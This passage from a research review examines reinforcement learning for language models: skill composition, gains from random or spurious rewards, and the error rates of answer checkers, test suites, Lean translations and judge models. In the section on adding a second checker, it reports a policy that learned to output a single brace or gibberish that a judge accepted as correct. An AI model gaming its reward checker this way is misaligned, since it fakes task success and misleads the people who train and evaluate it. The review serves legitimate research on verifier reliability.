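The most important difference is probably how often the models succeeded before reinforcement learning began. Cheng and colleagues' separately taught model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly. At a success rate of 24%, about nine in ten groups of eight responses contain both right and wrong ones, which gave the model many examples to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems that had at least three parts. Their model had never seen even two parts joined together, so it may have produced almost no correct responses to reinforce.

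Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this explanation with synthetic composition tasks and three small language models. Some models could reliably perform each skill but failed to improve under reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of supervised examples of composition gave these models some initial successes, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. Qu therefore recommends measuring before training whether the model has each necessary skill and whether it ever combines them successfully.

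The experiments also divided tasks into skills differently. Cheng and colleagues taught recall and reading separately, but both lessons included questions that linked two to five facts. The model had therefore already practised building chains, and the new task only required it to mix facts from both sources. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had practised sequences of operations within one problem but had never passed an answer from one problem to another. Learning to do that may have been a bigger step.

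Training settings may also have contributed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 training problems, while Cheng and colleagues used at least 12,800 combined questions in their main comparisons. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used a KL penalty weight of 0.05, 50 times DeepSeek's, which may have held the model back. But the same settings worked once their model had seen two-part examples, so they can't be the whole explanation.

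Whether reinforcement learning can teach composition seems to depend on what the model can already do. The evidence fits the claim that it can turn occasional successes at combining skills into a reliable ability, and that a few worked examples can supply those successes when the model has none.

### Choosing the right method

Another of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments shows how choosing between familiar methods can produce a large improvement. Some of their arithmetic problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They taught one model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both, using problems with two to five steps. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine steps:

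| Methods taught | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 steps | After practice on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

At first, the model that knew both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it learned to match the method to the problem, then spent much longer getting better at carrying the methods out. Neither of the other two models invented the method it hadn't learned. Practice on short problems also made those two models slightly worse at long ones, so the difficulty of the practice problems matters.

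Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar effect in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They removed every training puzzle built on the expression A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The base model could write such expressions, but it almost never used them on puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers sampled 512 times as many responses as in training. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, the model had learned when to use them.

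Some forms of expression remained difficult. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to write "A/" before it has worked out the complicated divisor. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote expressions that divide one number by a combination of three, 61% were correct, compared with 88% when each side of the division contained two numbers.

### Strategies absent from pretraining

Nobody can easily check whether a strategy appears in the pretraining text of a model like Qwen. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. Its rules replace a symbol with a short string or turn that string back into the symbol. The pretraining text contained only single applications of these rules, chained together at random.

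During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular symbol in at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit on harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts, which had not appeared in pretraining. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a".

At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers could check every step against the rules, they could see that the model first got better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps.

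The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so invalid shortcuts could earn it too. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why GRPO nevertheless favoured valid ones. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $n$ correct ones, and a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the correct responses and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages shows that the update favours or discourages the shortcut in proportion to

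$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

In a group with two correct and six wrong responses, a shortcut that appears in one correct response and five wrong ones gets 1/2 − 5/6, or −1/3, so GRPO makes it less likely. The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful responses and discards the rest. This trains the model to copy the bad shortcut from the successful response, without the failed responses that show it usually leads to a wrong answer. The model improved faster at first than with GRPO, but it soon levelled off and used many more invalid shortcuts.

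This is unusually good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the starting model effectively lacked. But the problems were hard because their ordinary solutions were too long to fit within the token limit. The model learned a more compact method, which is a narrower achievement than discovering how to solve a problem for which it had no method.

A second experiment, with Qwen3-4B, makes it less likely that the result holds only for tiny models. The researchers taught the model to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time and again made the harder problems too long for the limit. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine circuits used to test this, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that neither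 its examples nor its training problems had required.

### Harder problems, teachers and longer runs

Competition mathematics is much less tidy than these artificial tasks, and researchers have tried to extend models' abilities there by choosing training problems more carefully. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled up to 256 responses to each training problem to see which problems the current model solved easily, rarely or never. A teacher model then wrote solutions to a few problems near the limit of the current model's ability, and that model learned from the solutions before practising a suitable range of problems with GRPO. The researchers repeated the procedure three times.

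The new procedure raised pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After training with the new procedure, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they could previously solve, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

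This gain can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning, because each round also included between 20 and 43 solutions from the teacher, and the comparison has no model trained on those solutions alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on its first attempt and none of AIME 2024. Perhaps many of its responses were cut off or gave answers in a form the checker missed, in which case some of the improvement may have come from learning to complete responses and format answers correctly. The paper's tables also give conflicting values for several pass@1 results, so they're a poor guide to how much accuracy improved.

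Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, relied mainly on longer training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference model used for the KL penalty. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed however often they sampled it. Coverage had declined in Yue and colleagues' much shorter run, but that run used only competition problems, so the variety of ProRL's problems may matter as much as the number of steps. ProRL's starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what long training would do for a model fresh from pretraining.

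### Habits the base model already has

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave small Qwen and Llama models the same training on Countdown, and the Qwen model improved far more. They traced the difference to four behaviors already common in the Qwen model's responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target.

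To test this, they gave the Llama model examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it then improved about as much as the Qwen model. Examples that used the habits but ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the habits evidently mattered more than the correctness of the answers. This is presumably because a model that backtracks can try several approaches in one response and is more likely to reach an answer that earns a reward. Further pretraining on text rich in the same habits also helped.

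Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar in their artificial language, where they controlled all of the pretraining text. Their model learned shortcuts during reinforcement learning only if pretraining had shown it several contractions in a row. When they kept the total number of contractions about the same but scattered them more, the model learned far fewer shortcuts. A habit has to appear in pretraining in a form that reinforcement learning can build on, so when an experiment fails on one model family, the cause may lie more in that family's pretraining than in reinforcement learning.

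### Frontier systems

By September 2026, frontier systems had solved previously open mathematical problems, including some in the FrontierMath Erdős run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If no solution existed in the literature, the systems can't simply have repeated one from their training data. These results make it hard to argue that language models can only reproduce solutions people have already found.

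The successes of frontier systems reveal much less about what reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to test each system's base model on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. The developers haven't released those base models or fully disclosed how they trained the final systems. A system's success might come from better pretraining, worked solutions from earlier models, reinforcement learning or heavy computation on each problem, and most likely comes from some combination.

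Even access to a base model might not show whether reinforcement learning produced a skill. If a developer adds text full of checking and backtracking to pretraining, as Gandhi and colleagues did, later reinforcement learning will produce larger gains, and there is no obvious way to work out how much each stage contributed.

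## Why random or wrong rewards can raise test scores

Researchers can test how much the reward contributes to a gain by replacing it with noise and repeating the training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward rule between runs.

| A response gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
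|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the one the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

The researchers chose the wrong answers by taking the model's most frequent answer to each training problem and keeping only the problems where that answer was wrong. They suggest that such answers are often close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. A response also has to state a readable answer to earn the reward.

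The coin flip is harder to explain because it gives no information about correctness, unlike a sound verifier that makes occasional random errors. If the model is usually right, most of the rewarded responses will be correct, but so will most of the penalized ones. On average, a correct response gets an advantage of zero. Rewarding 30%, 70% or even 0.1% of responses at random, instead of half, also eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points.

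The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. With random and wrong rewards, the scores of Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models generally stayed flat or fell, although OLMo 2 improved substantially with correct rewards. The effect was also much weaker on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the changes from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points.

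### Clipping and reasoning in code

In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits each update. Implementations usually clip each token separately, and the usual setting of 0.2 places the limits 20% above and below the token's starting probability.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 and its band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Inside the band, random upward and downward pushes cancel out on average. If earlier updates have raised the probability above 0.6, only downward pushes count, so it tends to come back down. Below 0.4, only upward pushes count, so it tends to come back up.

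For a token that starts at a probability of 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token never reaches the upper limit. It gets an upward correction if it falls too far, but no downward correction when it rises. Over many updates, this imbalance should favor whatever the model was already likely to write.

Before training, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and wrote down an output itself. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

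Shao and colleagues also tested whether code caused the improvement. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, which helps explain why amplifying existing habits doesn't help every model. But code can't explain all the gains. When the researchers withheld rewards from any response containing "python", the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, while the reward for wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers also encouraged other useful habits, such as repeating text less.

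The evidence on clipping is more contradictory. Shao and colleagues disabled it in three ways and found no reliable improvement from random rewards, though some unclipped runs improved a lot. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and found that unclipped runs often improved while clipped runs could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model's output became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in both cases.

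Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while even a small consistent bias adds up over hundreds of updates. Their training runs are better evidence. Both groups saw large improvements without clipping, so it isn't necessary for a gain. Clipping might still make a gain more likely, but showing that would take many more runs with and without it.

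### Memorized test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining, which is known as contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly. The table gives the results in percent:

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
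|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Given the same partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could hardly have worked out so many answers without seeing the full questions. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, it answered only 2.0% correctly.

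This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show why random rewards would make the model produce the memorized answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to clipping. The tokens of a memorized answer already have high probabilities, so the imbalance from clipping favors them once the model has learned the expected answer format. Because this explanation depends on clipping as well as contamination, Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs count against it too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that training with such rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

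Wu and colleagues tested the contamination explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, 700 at a time. The answers were often long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems that largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined performance.

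However, the new problems in the experiment also involved a different task, long decimal arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, and the model may have had no habit that would help with it. Some evidence also suggests that the model wasn't just reciting answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. It may have memorized ways of solving familiar kinds of problems as well as particular answers.

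### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Before the division by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those responses a combined advantage of $n(1-n/G)$. Coin flips reduce this, on average, by

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. This fits the observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training when the model starts out strong.

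The formula for the average loss of advantage under random rewards doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. The loss equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards don't favor correct responses on average. The formula is also symmetrical, so a weak model with two correct responses out of 16 loses the same 1.75 as a strong one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that less of a strong model's loss comes from rewarding wrong responses, but that doesn't favor correct ones either.

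Their experiments further support the idea. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards, before the training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. When trained on past AIME problems, which are harder, this model and the stronger QwQ-32B improved early on, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy drifted with little gain.

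So the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math. But contamination could still explain the distilled Llama result, because Chen and colleagues say that the distilled model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked test problems by generating new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. They used versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that its developers had saved throughout training. The model scored 2.5% at the end of ordinary pretraining. Correct rewards then raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3.

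The next version came from early in mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text. It started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 versions from mid-training, average changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Shao and colleagues' flat result for one OLMo 2 model is therefore compatible with large gains for another.

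Leaked copies of the test problems can't explain these gains. But the mid-training text may have contained many similar problems, so the result doesn't rule out familiarity with problems of this kind.

Mao and colleagues then trained the last pretraining version and the first mid-training version on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the mid-training version, it gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining version gained 2.9. When they came from the pretraining version, the mid-training version gained 4.5 points and the pretraining version 0.6. Because both versions learned from the same responses, response quality can't explain the difference, which counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation. However, the second comparison depends largely on one of the mid-training version's 16 runs, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounts for nearly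 all of the 4.5-point average gain.

Another experiment suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning to use existing skills on request. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. A version of the model from later in mid-training started at 20.5% on real problems, and its best run ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The random tokens contained no mathematics, so the model must already have had the skills. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to generate its answers more reliably.

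### What would separate the explanations

If clipping causes the gains, training without it should eliminate them across many runs. Shao and colleagues' main comparison fits this prediction, but Chen and colleagues' runs contradict it.

If contamination causes the gains from random or wrong rewards, those gains should disappear on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results and the small changes on AIME 2025 fit that prediction for Qwen, but Mao and colleagues' results show that at least one model can gain without contamination.

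Mao and colleagues found that two models trained on the same responses and rewards improved by different amounts, which suggests that a model's initial accuracy alone doesn't determine how much it improves.

The most informative experiment would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data includes the test problems, then train both with random rewards many times, with and without clipping. None of these groups ran that experiment. The most likely explanation is that random updates sometimes make a useful existing behavior more common, and that this behavior differs between models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it could be writing code, recalling answers or following the requested format, and probably all three contribute.

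### Crediting a gain to the reward

These results cast doubt on research that tests a new reward only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on other model families, one that uses the model's own majority answers as labels and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. The same doubt applies to sharpening without training, because the power-sampling gain on MATH-500 described earlier was also measured on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

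A random-reward control should use the same model, prompts and number of steps as the main experiment. In Shao and colleagues' results, training with majority-vote labels raised scores by 27.1 points, 5.7 more than training with random rewards. The 5.7-point difference is a fairer estimate of what the labels contributed, but it is still approximate because different rewards can improve a model in different ways. With correct rewards, for example, the use of code rose at first and then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words.

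Researchers should also run the random-reward control several times and report the average score. Picking the run with the best test score means using information about correctness that the rewards did not contain.

A low starting score can also make the gain from training look larger. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 only returned it to the score it could get without the template. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting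 model is given better prompts, which requires no training.

A gain is good evidence that the reward taught the model something if it clearly exceeds the gain from random rewards, appears in several model families and holds up on problems newer than the models. Gains from correct rewards have met some of these conditions. Correct rewards helped Qwen on arithmetic it had never seen, and they raised OLMo 2's accuracy by 79.5 points at a stage where random rewards added 4.3.

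## Where verifiers make mistakes

Research on random rewards compares them with "correct" rewards, but a program assigns those too, and it makes mistakes. These can come from a wrong reference answer, the way the verifier extracts or compares answers, a test suite, a badly translated formal statement or a judge model.

Nearly all the error rates below come from fixed sets of responses that researchers collected and scored once. A policy's responses keep changing during training, so the same verifier can have very different error rates by the end of a run.

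### The reference answer

A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, and better comparison software can't fix it. If the key lists 12 but the true answer is 14, the verifier rejects every response that gets 14 and rewards any response that gets 12.

Gupta and Joshi collect several estimates of how often references are wrong. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgments on individual steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors. Another group tried to build a deliberately wrong answer key from a model's mistakes, but 16.4% of the answers they used were correct. These had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

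### Extracting and comparing the answer

Suppose the reference answer is 15 and a response ends, "Each child gets 15 sweets, so the two of them get 30." A checker that takes the first number it finds will accept this, although the response's answer is 30. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a checker with this fault and tested it on 120 wrong responses designed to expose such errors. The checker accepted 100. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced that number to 28, and stricter number matching reduced it to zero.

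Ray also tested math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only if the designer requires the marking. A stricter checker rejected all ten, but it could read only 76% of the test cases, compared with 90% for math-verify. These tests were small and artificial, so they show possible errors but can't be used to estimate how often those errors occur.

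Once the checker has an answer, it must decide whether that answer equals the reference. Unlike a text-matching checker, a numerical checker can match "0.5" with "1/2" by converting both to decimals. It needs a tolerance because a model may round 1/3 to 0.3333. A symbolic checker uses algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions is zero, so it can match √8 with 2√2 if the software can read both.

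Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how well four configurations of such checkers recognise equivalent answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. The headline result is that acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. However, Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it claims to handle. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, includes every form:

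| Checker | Accepted, forms it claims to handle (%) | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath's text comparison | 95.2 | about 87 |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| math-verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| math-verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8 | about 42 |

The text comparison ranks first in the first column partly because it isn't described as handling sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every rewrite of those kinds.

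The text comparison rejected 25.4% of rewrites that switched between a fraction and a decimal, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in math-verify's default setting, which accepted 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so a checker that rejects 20% of the rewrites won't necessarily reject 20% of correct responses. Xin didn't train any models with these checkers.

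The audit also found false positives. The checker with three kinds of comparison allowed a numerical difference of one part in 10,000. It therefore accepted all 206 answers that were off by one when the reference answer was at least 10,000, and none when the reference answer was smaller. The overall false-positive rate of 16% does not show this cutoff. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, which often have large answers.

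### How many correct responses checkers reject

Real responses give a better idea of how often checkers fail. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, sampled responses to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

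They then tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was at least 99% in every case. Recall, the share of correct responses that are accepted, ranged from 78% to 95%, so the checkers denied a reward to between 5% and 22% of correct responses. One rejected answer was 45° where the key had π/4. On general science questions, whose answers vary more, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Recall was also lower for the stronger reasoning models, perhaps because they solve problems with more complicated answers.

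High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, because precision also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are correct, and a verifier accepts 81 of those and one of the 10 wrong ones. Its precision is 81/82, or nearly 99%, but its false-positive rate is 10%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. A rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 responses that had a properly marked answer. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with one verdict. The most common cause of a wrong rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as writing a range as an inequality instead of an interval.

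The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct. It isn't a false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, although Xin cites it as one and the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all responses. Suppose a checker accepts 700 responses, all correct, and rejects 200, of which 77 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is 77 out of 777, or about 10%.

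### Adding a second checker

Both groups tried to recover the lost responses with a small language model that examines only what the rule-based checker rejects. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a set of competition problems, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks started at 41.0. The table puts each verifier's accuracy on fixed responses beside the result of training with it:

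| Verifier | Precision, fixed responses (%) | Recall, fixed responses (%) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 99.5 | 93.5 | 55.0 |
| With a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 98.6 | 96.8 | 57.3 |
| With the same small model, fine-tuned to judge answers | 98.3 | 97.3 | 55.6 |

The two combined verifiers performed almost identically on fixed responses, but training with them went very differently. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy got worse. The policy had learned to write a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, so it doesn't reflect the later decline.

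Another fine-tuned judge, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first, didn't cause this problem. The policy trained with it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% when trained with the rule-based checker alone. Accuracy on a fixed set is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. With so few runs, though, the smaller differences in score may be partly due to chance.

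TinyV, a small checker built by Xu and colleagues, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to answer "True" or "False". It added only 6% overhead to training. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.8% to 54.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of this gain came from one of the four benchmarks, which the researchers had built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.6% to 68.7% on that benchmark, while its average on the other three rose by only about 0.2 points.

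The conditions also favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose training questions on which the rule-based checker had made mistakes. At the start of a previous run on difficult questions, the rule-based checker rejected every response for about half of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. Wrong rejections therefore removed the training signal from about 15% of the prompts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that using a strong model as the verifier matters more when the answers are hard to check. If nearly every answer is a plain number, a second checker has few mistakes to correct.

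### Why tests accept wrong programs

A test suite can pass a wrong program because it checks only a limited number of inputs. Suppose a task asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests use 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year divides by four passes all three but wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. Adding 1900 to the tests rules out this program, but there are always other wrong programs that give the right output on every tested input.

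Small test suites miss errors that larger ones catch. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 19% to 29%. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one base model's programs that a larger suite rejected. But when researchers inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong. The larger suite had rejected some correct programs, so the 15.3% figure overstates the original tests' false positives.

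The same problem affects tests for real software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in an existing codebase. In a 2026 audit by Rajan, which Gupta and Joshi cite, a patch known to be wrong passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks whose tests accepted at least one wrong patch, so the share of a model's typical wrong patches that would pass could be different.

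### Why tests reject correct programs

Tests can also check for things that the task never mentioned. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description omitted.

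One test for pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code, tries to import a function called "get_annotation". A solution that uses a different name fails before the test can check what the function does. Another task, from the algebra library SymPy, came from a code change that fixed three separate problems. OpenAI explains that the task description mentions only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed.

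OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. That figure covers several kinds of fault, and a summary by the news aggregator NeuronFeed, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, lists overly strict tests among them.

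The tests in SWE-bench Verified can pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one, sometimes on the same task. Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but each new test may also require behavior that the task description doesn't specify.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean's gives a much stronger guarantee than a test suite, because a proof it accepts holds for every case the formal statement covers. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the checker can't check whether the translation is faithful.

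Suppose a problem concerns every number between 2 and 3, but its formal translation mistakenly assumes that x is greater than 3 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the formal statement is true whatever its conclusion, and a model can get a reward for a trivial proof without solving the original problem. A translation can also omit a necessary condition and make a true claim false. The formal version then has no valid proof, so even a model that solves the original problem gets no reward.

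Both faults occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements like the one above and statements that nobody could prove. Automated checks produced these findings, and the auditors confirmed 398 of them by machine proof, so not all of them are established errors. Another system translated each proposed answer into a formal statement and then tried to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 99% for simple answer checkers. The translation probably introduced the errors, since the proof checker itself is very reliable.

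### Judge models

A judge model can recognise an equivalent answer that no programmer anticipated, but it can also approve a wrong answer because it looks plausible. Gupta and Joshi give these error rates, all measured on fixed sets of responses:

| Verifier | Tested on | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Correct responses rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0 | 10.4 |
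| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct and artificially corrupted responses | 2.0 | 39.2 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria | Medical questions | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria | Science questions | 19.8 | 4.4 |

The first two rows, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), are the easiest to compare. On the same benchmark, the judge produced more false positives and more false negatives than the rule-based checker. AceMath-7B-RM instead rejected far too many correct responses. Its false-positive rate may be low partly because the corrupted responses could be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. In the last two rows, each error is a disagreement with a panel of frontier models about whether a response met a criterion, and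 the panel may also be wrong.

A given false-positive rate does more harm on harder problems. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 20 of 100 attempts and the MATH-500 judge from the table scores all 100. The judge accepts about 17 of the 20 correct responses and 27 of the 80 wrong ones, so more than 60% of the rewards go to wrong responses. If the policy instead solves a problem in 90 of 100 attempts, about 4% of the rewards go to wrong responses.

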